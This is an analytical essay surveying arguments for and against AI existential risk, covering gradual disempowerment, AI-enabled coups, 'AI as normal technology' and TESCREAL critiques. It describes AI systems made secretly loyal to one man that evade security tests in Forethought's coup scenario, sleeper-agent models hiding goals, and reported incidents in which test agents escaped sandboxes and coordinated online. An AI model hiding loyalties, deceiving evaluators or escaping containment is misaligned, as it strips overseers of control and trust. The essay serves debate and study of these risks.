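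They give Bing's Sydney persona as a small early example. Users posted its outbursts online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same persona. The harm was minor, but Sydney spread partly because models could easily reproduce it, whereas older cultural patterns needed human minds to spread.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI before AI working alone could replace them. If these teams are more efficient, they will win even if working with AI leaves their human members with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. Important work would then drift away from human values while humans were still nominally doing it. The study doesn't treat all deference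 to AI as a problem, since someone who follows good advice may lose nothing.

### A state that no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government raises 100 units of tax a year, 80 of them from ordinary people. If it treats them so badly that their payments halve, it loses 40 units, or 40% of its revenue. Now suppose AI companies grow until total revenue reaches 200 units, of which ordinary people pay only 10. If their payments halve, the government loses 5 units, or 2.5%. It now collects twice as much tax but has much less financial reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or cooperative.

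Something like this already happens in rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. By contrast, they credit the need for educated workers with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Norway, an oil-rich and secure democracy, is one exception to the pattern, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its people to work.

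Next, the government automates its security forces. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. Autonomous weapons would remove this check unless somebody designed them to refuse such orders. The government could also use surveillance systems to predict protests and stop them before they grew. It then automates the courts and the civil service, where human officials now use discretion in applying the rules. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complicated for citizens to use without their own AI.

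Each of these steps can be reasonably defended. Rival countries are automating their armies, and software can't be bribed. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections could continue on schedule, but a government that ignored the voters would no longer risk a mutiny or a ruinous tax strike.

So far the example shows only that the state would have less reason to treat people well, not that it would have a reason to treat them badly. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, suggested one in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. If everyone lived on a basic income from the state, the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the state to give your group more, so many citizens would become full-time activists. Their demands would compete with other uses for the money. The resources that keep one person alive might run millions of virtual beings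 who seemed more deserving, and supporting "legacy" humans could come to look irresponsible. This argument is much more speculative than the point about taxes.

### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds would only shift the problem. People would then depend on the state for their income as well as their rights, just when the state needed them least. Other remedies have similar problems. If officials policed AI-made culture to protect the public, they would gain power over what the public reads and believes. Giving voters more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to the influence of AI-made culture on their views.

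Companies would meanwhile have the money and motive to speed up this process. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes, and AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require any AI system to scheme for power, because people and institutions following ordinary incentives could produce the outcome on their own.

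They do think intervention is possible. They would track AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, require human oversight of critical decisions, and develop AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind one that didn't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

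### Small harms that end in a collapse

In the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, society could keep running very efficiently while ignoring people. A slow catastrophe could also end with society collapsing. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" model with an "accumulative" one. In the first, one abrupt event causes extinction or irreversible decline. In the second, a series of smaller disruptions wears down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society never recovers.

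| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| **Spread** | Quickly, through nearly every system | Through particular sectors, whose problems then interact |
| **Build-up** | Rapid and in one direction | Gradual, with partial recoveries before the trigger |
| **Suitable oversight** | Central control of advanced AI | Many bodies watching different sectors and sharing data |

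Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and badly secured household devices have given hackers access to everything. Governments constantly watch their citizens, few of whom trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Governments might have coordinated a recovery if people believed what they were told and each country were not busy with its own crisis. Instead, regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

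If Kasirzadeh is right, the common division between AI's social harms and its existential risks is a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton drew this division in 2023, when he told CNN that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative model, disinformation and mass surveillance can be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

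Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her answer explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy did recover from COVID.

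Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the real world is complicated too, and proposes monitoring for signs that society is nearing a critical threshold. She leaves where such thresholds lie to later work. Until they are identified, almost any series of harmful events could seem to confirm the model.

### A few people with obedient AI

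A state that doesn't need human soldiers is also easier to seize. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take power in an established democracy. Coups are rare in such countries because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Robots built to obey one leader would not need persuading. They would not have to make up the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

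Forethought illustrates the danger with a story set in 2030. The US government puts all advanced AI development into a single project under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. An AI adviser that only Reeves can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and each generation of AI builds this loyalty into the next. Security tests miss the loyalty because no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect it. The military buys drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

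Reeves has three advantages that Forethought regards as separate risk factors. He commands a workforce loyal to him alone, he can hide that loyalty in systems other people use, and he has exclusive access to the most capable AI. Each would make a coup easier, and they reinforce one another. Wiblin (2025) covers two other routes in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. A private group could build its own automated army, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances from inside.

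Reeves's AI is aligned only with him, much as the AI in Bostrom's shrieks is aligned only with a small group. Forethought thinks the risk exists even if alignment fails, because someone might use AI that only pretended to be loyal to seize power in a coup, and then lose that power to the AI.

There is some evidence for secret loyalties. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought concedes that the deception it knew of in 2025 was basic and easy to spot, and that secretly altering a major model would then have been very hard because so many people worked on it. It expects this protection to weaken as AI takes over AI development.

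A coup in one country, like Bostrom's ten-year Reich, would be terrible but not necessarily existential. Forethought adds that the country leading in AI might be able to dominate all the others, and that a ruler who had replaced every human supporter with AI could stay in power indefinitely. The existential claim requires both global domination and indefinite rule, though how long such rule could last is a separate question.

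Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. Some of these countermeasures conflict with other safety measures. Keeping the most dangerous AI away from the public protects against terrorists, but it also gives the few people with access a bigger advantage.

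### Would owners and voters keep control?

Davidson takes the danger of coups very seriously but is much less worried about gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that human wages could disappear but doesn't think human power would disappear with them. He argues that, by default, the income from AI systems will go to the humans who own them. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would be so easy to copy that competition might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects this to concentrate wealth among a small number of people, which he considers a serious risk, but he sees little reason why those people would lose control. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

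Jan Kulveit replied that legal control can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, as its predecessors have since about the 13th century, but the King no longer has much say over the taxes or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like an ordinary takeover. Kulveit's example shows that a title can survive without the power that once went with it, but the objection is a good one, because this history is a poor model for a change that nobody notices.

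A further reply was that people would depend more heavily on their property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single failure by the state to protect their income could be disastrous.

Davidson also asked why a government's AI would serve the government as an institution against the wishes of the people running it. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. He argued that humans will end up rubber-stamping the decisions of AI systems that are loyal to the US government in general, while systems loyal to the president personally will turn the republic into a dictatorship. Which of these happens may matter little for anyone except the president. Davidson's objection is strong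 against the claim that all humans would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that humanity could lose its future, because a few owners could waste that future too.

Some writers question whether losing control would be bad. Davidson points out that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of power might be good from an impartial point of view, as many people now consider the decline of the aristocracy to have been. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes humanity in the care of a powerful and loving AI as living under a "benevolent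 dictator". Such a future might be pleasant, but people who could no longer change the arrangement would have no remedy if the AI were wrong about what was good for them.

### Would aligned assistants warn people?

Davidson expects leaders to foresee the danger. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. If alignment is solved, they can ask a truthful superintelligence where their policies will lead. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and none of them wants to lose power.

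The first reply is that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Leaders might also hear good advice and knowingly take a bad deal. One participant in the exchange imagined a leader reasoning that he could be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let his AI do as it pleased. Once some people accept such bargains, others have to compete with them, and even those who care about the distant future may feel forced to accept similar bargains.

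*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that people in general, not just leaders, could lose power even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI assistant, because companies and states would have AI too. In the essay's illustration, individuals start with 60% of the power in the world, companies with 20% and states with 20%. If AI doubled what individuals could do and tripled what organisations could do (the multipliers are invented), the individuals' share would fall to 50%. Personal assistants would still help somewhat, according to the essay.

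Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined AI companies selling assistants that flatter their users, because customers prefer them and truthful ones make the companies look bad. In this scenario, people adopt ideologies in which nothing of value is being lost, and treat warnings as personal attacks. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still rated it below the danger from power-seeking AI, partly because assistants will have to be truthful about anything people can check, and that truthfulness may extend to things people can't check.

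### Could people correct the drift?

A slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, which Davidson considers a reason to leave much of the work until later. A takeover or coup, by contrast, might be unstoppable by the time anyone saw it. But slowness can also hide a problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in armed forces may decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. The concept still needs a formal definition, the paper adds, so there is no defined threshold at which to raise an alarm.

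The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks people would notice and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might hold the process back. In their scenarios, the public are almost spectators. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than weavers were. He also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere, because the United States, the European Union and China regulate it so differently. A loss of control that is both global and permanent therefore seems unlikely to him.

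Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt but expect AI-backed security forces to suppress it. History gives them some support, since Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI might change that. People have leverage while the economy and the army still depend on them, and the strikes and protests so far suggest that some will resist before that dependence ends. Differences between countries offer protection only if those that keep humans in charge can compete with those that don't.

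Jedlička allows that resistance could end badly. He imagines a powerful bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing a movement of people who have lost their jobs or their autonomy to it. The conflict could begin before any superintelligence existed, because people would be reacting to the expectation of one.

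## The case that there is no credible route from AI to the end of humanity

Many people who expect AI to do real damage still don't believe it could end humanity. They argue that intelligence alone can't kill eight billion people. Something would first have to happen in laboratories, power stations or armies, and these sceptics say nobody has described a believable sequence of such events.

### AI as normal technology

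Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed this position most fully. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades and regard it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

Their argument begins with how long an invention takes to change anything. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage can only happen so fast. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. In AI, the program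 AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed over two decades of trial and error because their mistakes can kill people.

Slow adoption gives people time to find faults in AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it uses up the whole Earth. Suppose a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let a machine like that run a factory.

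Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Engineers can give a program only the access its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit, and use simpler, more reliable AI to watch it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

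Narayanan and Kapoor say that to judge whether a superintelligence would outthink whoever set its limits, we should compare AI with people who are using AI themselves. In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to a computer, because fast calculation decides the game. They think few important tasks are like chess in this respect. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

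Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for skill in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes more from tools than from biology, and that better AI will improve human ability too.

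The shopping robot is an easy case because its faults are obvious, whereas the patient, deceptive system that MIRI worries about would pass every small test. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", arguing that testers can examine a system's internals and that advances in AI help to detect deception as well as enable it. They admit that the value of examining internals depends on how far researchers develop the tools to do it. Without such tools, slow adoption offers much less protection against a patient deceiver than against a literal-minded robot.

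Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and research might show whether it is. They think it may be like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. No amount of observation would settle the risk of nuclear war in this way. The distinction is useful, but a risk that may turn out to be zero still deserves attention until research shows that it is, as the asteroid did while the estimate stood at 2%.

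The paper leaves out military AI, which involves classified systems and needs its own analysis, so it barely addresses the automated armies that Forethought worries about. It also does not try to predict what comes after the world it describes, because that would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

### How the argument fared in 2026

The economic part has held up well so far. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs and had pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which only 37% said AI contributed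 to their operating profits.

But many of their opponents also expect a slow start. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, calls it a non sequitur to conclude from gradual early effects that AI is like past technologies. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both teams, the *AI 2027* writers expect continuous progress that speeds up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Ordinary employment figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence for either side.

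Slow adoption also doesn't slow attackers, who can cause harm without retraining a workforce or reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan stress this in their May essay, and base their case about misuse on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have been far better than unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. They have mainly helped defenders.

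They admit that the transition was rough. For a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and AI might upset the balance again, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids exposed. They also call governments' efforts at resilience "underwhelming" and blame years of accumulated procedure in Washington. So by their own account, one of the main protections they rely on is not yet in place.

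The summer's escapes are harder to reconcile with their view. They involved Anthropic as well as OpenAI. NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also broke out of test environments and gained access to outside systems. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work on a set of problems without internet access, but they escaped and coordinated with one another to look for solutions online.

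Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this an ordinary control failure, one that killed nobody and that people noticed and can learn from. But two of the world's best-funded AI companies failed at the kind of containment that Narayanan and Kapoor had said didn't seem hard. Their 2025 guide also said that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but these models were still in testing.

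The forecasting prediction is only that no AI will clearly beat trained teams, so it would still hold if an AI tied with them.

The biggest threat to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that it would begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models able to overcome the limits they describe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a program can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. For example, a much smarter AI would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

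In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the *AI 2027* writers, published predictions for the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. This record supports the proponents' claim that limits on what AI can do are often short-lived, but also the sceptics' claim that knowing what AI can do is little help in predicting its effects on society.

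### From a hostile machine to the last human

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI companies, responded two days after Coxon resigned with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and agreed that the companies were guilty of hubris. He also accepted that AI was already causing harm and that many of its risks were real. He rejected only the prediction that it might kill everyone by 2030.

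For AI to end humanity, machines would have to try to take over, which Marcus doesn't expect soon, and be superintelligent, which he presumes will happen eventually. People would also have to fail to unplug them. Even then, Marcus writes, somebody must explain how a motive and superior intelligence would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen a sophisticated answer, and he accuses the pessimists of underrating humanity and knowing nothing about how war works.

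Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* reports that Coxon has admitted he finds specific scenarios "very difficult to convey". It also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who dismisses the arguments as enticing "sci-fi".

The usual reply is that a route can be likely even if no one can foresee it. A beginner who plays the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing any of its moves in advance, and anyone who could predict them all would play as well as it does. This is a good answer to the claim that a missing scenario proves AI is safe. But the beginner's confidence comes from a long record of games under fixed rules, and there is no record of superintelligences fighting human societies. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about chess as a model for the world also apply here.

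Marcus is also right that defeating an enemy is much easier than killing all its members. Wars nearly always leave survivors. But this objection has less force against the wider existential claim, which doesn't require everyone to die.

### A prediction nobody can test

Heidy Khlaaf objects that nobody can falsify the prediction. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the security specialist Michael Vermeer similarly criticised the "untestable assumptions" behind extinction forecasts.

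A rough calculation shows why Khlaaf's complaint has force. Suppose you are evenly split between two views, one that gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade and one that gives it no chance at all. The decade passes and everyone is alive. The first view had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 100%, so your confidence in the first should now be

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

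or 47%. Ten years of survival would have moved you by three percentage points, and the only result that could prove the pessimists right would leave nobody to record it.

Proponents can reply that the steps before extinction are easier to test than extinction itself. Researchers can check whether models deceive their evaluators, resist shutdown or help people make pathogens, and a model that escapes from its test environment is already evidence about one step. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the asteroid also assumes that research could settle some of the uncertainty. The confident claim that AI will never kill everyone is no easier to verify in advance. These replies reduce Khlaaf's objection to a demand that people who predict extinction say which observations would make them less worried. Carlsmith's argument meets that demand much better than the argument in *If Anyone Builds It,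 Everyone Dies*.

### The virus and the warhead

Sebastian Benthall, who develops software for modelling large systems of interacting agents, thinks the debate has picked the wrong hazard. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a formula used to analyse risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposure is what could be lost, in this case all human lives from the disaster until the Sun burns out. The vulnerability is how badly the hazard would damage it. Benthall says the direct hazard is the virus if AI helps somebody design a supervirus that kills everyone, or the warheads if AI sets off a nuclear war.

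Virologists and nuclear experts should therefore judge whether these things could happen, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of either field. People who are frightened of superviruses should also be demanding better epidemiology, stronger public health institutions and legal liability for anyone who makes one. Benthall, who supports AI regulation, finds it odd that people are alarmed about AI instead. He argues that if a supervirus is possible at all, someone will probably invent it eventually without AI, and AI only makes that happen sooner.

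Better defences against pandemics would help no matter who or what made the virus, so this part of his advice is hard to fault. The point about dates is weaker, because AI could also increase the number of people able to make a supervirus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million of those people would release it. The expected number of releases is 0.001 if 1,000 people are able to make one, and rises to 10 if AI increases that group to 10 million.

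The proponents' deeper objection is that AI differs from a tool if it acts on its own goals. Geoffrey Hinton made this argument on the BBC the day Benthall wrote, and suggested that anyone curious about life below the top intelligence should "go ask a chicken". Benthall's formula works well for a flood, which doesn't search for the lowest part of the wall. But an intelligent adversary may respond to one closed route by finding another, and in that case the AI itself is the hazard common to all the routes.

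Benthall accepts that this is a different kind of threat but still wants to know where humanity is vulnerable to it. He suggests studying three practical questions that the comparison with chickens doesn't answer: how some humans have used technology to dominate others, whether people could sabotage the supply of energy and components that AI depends on, and who would pay the running costs of an AI that was trying to dominate humanity.

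### Agents without supervision

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport also wants to replace the word "AI" with a more exact term. In Benthall's account of Newport's argument, the danger comes mainly from "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An agent built on one can take actions, such as running code or moving money, as well as answer questions. A long-horizon agent works towards a goal for a long time.

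Developers can change everything this description refers to. They could give agents shorter jobs, fewer dangerous tools and more supervision. A chatbot that helps a pupil with algebra would fall outside the description. Newport's definition would therefore give regulators a much smaller target than all of AI. Benthall likes it but doesn't think it is precise enough, because it leaves open how long a horizon would be too long and how much dangerous equipment would be too much.

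Newport's distinction narrows the problem without showing that the problem is small. Business Today notes that people want agents because they can do complicated work without a human checking every step, so companies have a commercial reason to build what Newport warns about. The Hugging Face incident also suggests that developers don't fully control what an agent has access to, since OpenAI's agents were meant to have no internet access and got it anyway. Newport's distinction can still be right, but supervisors have to check what an agent can actually reach as well as what they intended to give it.

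### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun thinks people fear intelligent machines because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He told Lex Fridman that evolution gave that desire to humans, baboons and chimpanzees, but not to orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary. If he is right, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human without wanting to rule anybody, unless someone built that desire into it.

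LeCun also expects good AI to restrain bad AI. Koçak and colleagues break his reasoning down into premises. He assumes that each person will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that the assistant will block the manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also assumes that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. New technologies have always prompted countermeasures, and he expects the contest between them to continue without a decisive moment.

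Most proponents worry about instrumental convergence, not about AI inheriting an ape's ambition. The agents in the Hugging Face incident needed no urge to dominate to seek internet access, which helped them do well on a test. This is a long way from seizing control of a country, but it shows that LeCun's point about apes can't settle the matter alone.

His argument about countermeasures is stronger, provided the assistants are trustworthy. If every company trains its assistants in roughly the same way, the assistants could all share a hidden fault. Roman Yampolskiy, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expects no second attempt, and he compares permanent safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century. This is a good argument that safety can't be guaranteed, but a much weaker one that disaster is likely, since people live with many machines that nobody can guarantee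 for a hundred years.

### Impossible, or just not soon?

Few of these sceptics say that AI could never end humanity. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually and limits his denial to the near future. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid concern and says he is glad that people study them, though he expects AI's major effects to take decades. He and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as people usually define it, either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about much more than timing.

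Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has said that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. But he told Mounk that, while he couldn't categorically rule out extinction by AI, he put it on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. He called it a "made-up risk", unlike biological and nuclear war, which he considers real risks.

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator with no connection to the Princeton professor of the same surname, put the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He expects recursive self-improvement within a year, but argues that the market will stop any one system from taking control of the future, because AI development has many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Yet he also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 humans will have replaced every biological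 body with a silicon one, which he evidently wouldn't count as doom. If there is a real chance that everyone will make that change willingly, it is hard to see how the chance of anyone being forced into it could be exactly zero.

Sceptics who dispute only the timing have a much easier position to defend, and their views are closer to those of the people they criticise. Someone could agree with everything Marcus wrote about 2030 and still accept Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% by 2070.

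## The case that the idea itself misleads and serves particular interests

Narayanan, Kapoor and Marcus accept the terms of the argument about AI and extinction but reject one or more of its premises. Other critics think arguing about the premises concedes too much. They ask where the idea of existential risk came from, who chose its terms and who makes money from it. Few of them think AI is harmless, and some would be stricter with AI companies than the people they criticise would be.

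### Seven ideologies and the word "potential"

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century is at the root of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do nearly any intellectual work. Gebru studies bias in AI, and Torres belonged to the longtermist movement for years before deciding that it was dangerous.

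Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to make people far more capable. Extropians and cosmists also want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect a machine that rapidly improves itself. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning, and effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, connects these themes.

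Torres explained the history in a public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Early eugenicists tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and some suggested going further and producing a superior successor species. Genetic engineering offered a new way to pursue this in the 1970s. By the early 1990s a transhumanist movement had formed, and Bostrom belonged to it. According to Torres, he first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and added utilitarian ones a year later. If this is right, "potential" was a loaded word from the start. It meant a future of enhanced or digital minds spread across space, and a society that turned down that future would by definition have suffered a catastrophe.

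Torres also argues that the people who fear AGI and the people racing to build it both hope to become digital, live indefinitely and colonise space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Gebru says she could ignore these ideas while they were on the fringe of her field, but that their supporters now fund some of its largest companies. She and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, instead of a single system meant to do everything.

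Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the two camps share assumptions, just as Republicans and Democrats would strike a medieval peasant as agreeing on a lot, such as choosing leaders by vote. But Brennan denies that everyone who holds one of the seven views holds the rest. Plenty of effective altruists fear AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Caring about people who don't exist yet doesn't require an exotic philosophy either, since most victims of climate change haven't been born. In Brennan's view, the real dispute is about whether AI might kill everyone within 30 years, and people's answers to that factual question determine whether they worry more about AI or the climate.

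### Does it matter where an idea came from?

Rejecting a belief because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Astrologers contributed a good deal to astronomy, but nobody doubts the predicted date of an eclipse for that reason. Likewise, Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on anyone's hopes for space settlement, so a history of those hopes can't refute it.

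The field's history is a stronger objection to its definition of "potential" than to its testable claims, because no experiment can show that a definition is correct. A reader who doesn't care whether digital minds ever fill the galaxy has no reason to call their absence a catastrophe just because the field's founders did. The same reader can still think human extinction would be terrible.

Origins also matter to anyone who believes in the danger mainly because so many experts do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each expert who reaches this view independently doubles the odds that it is true. Ten of them multiply the odds by

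2¹⁰ = 1,024

If all ten picked up the view from one small circle of friends, their agreement may count as little more evidence than a single opinion, which only doubles the odds. This is the most damaging use of Gebru and Torres's argument, because it makes long lists of signatories less impressive. It does less to weaken the testimony of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became known for getting neural networks to work, or that of the Chinese officials who warned about loss of control in 2024. They too may have learned some of the arguments from Bostrom's readers, so they may not be fully independent.

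### Who should define a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) say they think the study of human extinction is overdue, but they criticise the field for what they call its "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whether it comes from existing people or from adding new ones.

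Very few people hold all three views. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the much broader family that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. A few very rich donors paid for much of the research. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, funded by a co-founder of Facebook and his wife, had spent $196 million on potential risks from AI by December 2021. Most of the researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

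Cremer and Kemp object to a small group acting on behalf of everyone else on views that few people hold, though they don't claim those views are false. They point out that, under the original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without inventing much, just as it would if it died in a nuclear war next year. They also criticise the policies that come out of the field. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions, but a dictator might want to take over such a system. Toby Ord ranked AI above every other existential risk, then recommended more research into safe AGI rather than a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp suspect that only people who badly want AGI would choose that course.

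Their main proposal is to divide the field into four subjects:

- Extinction ethics: how good or bad the end of humanity would be, and why.
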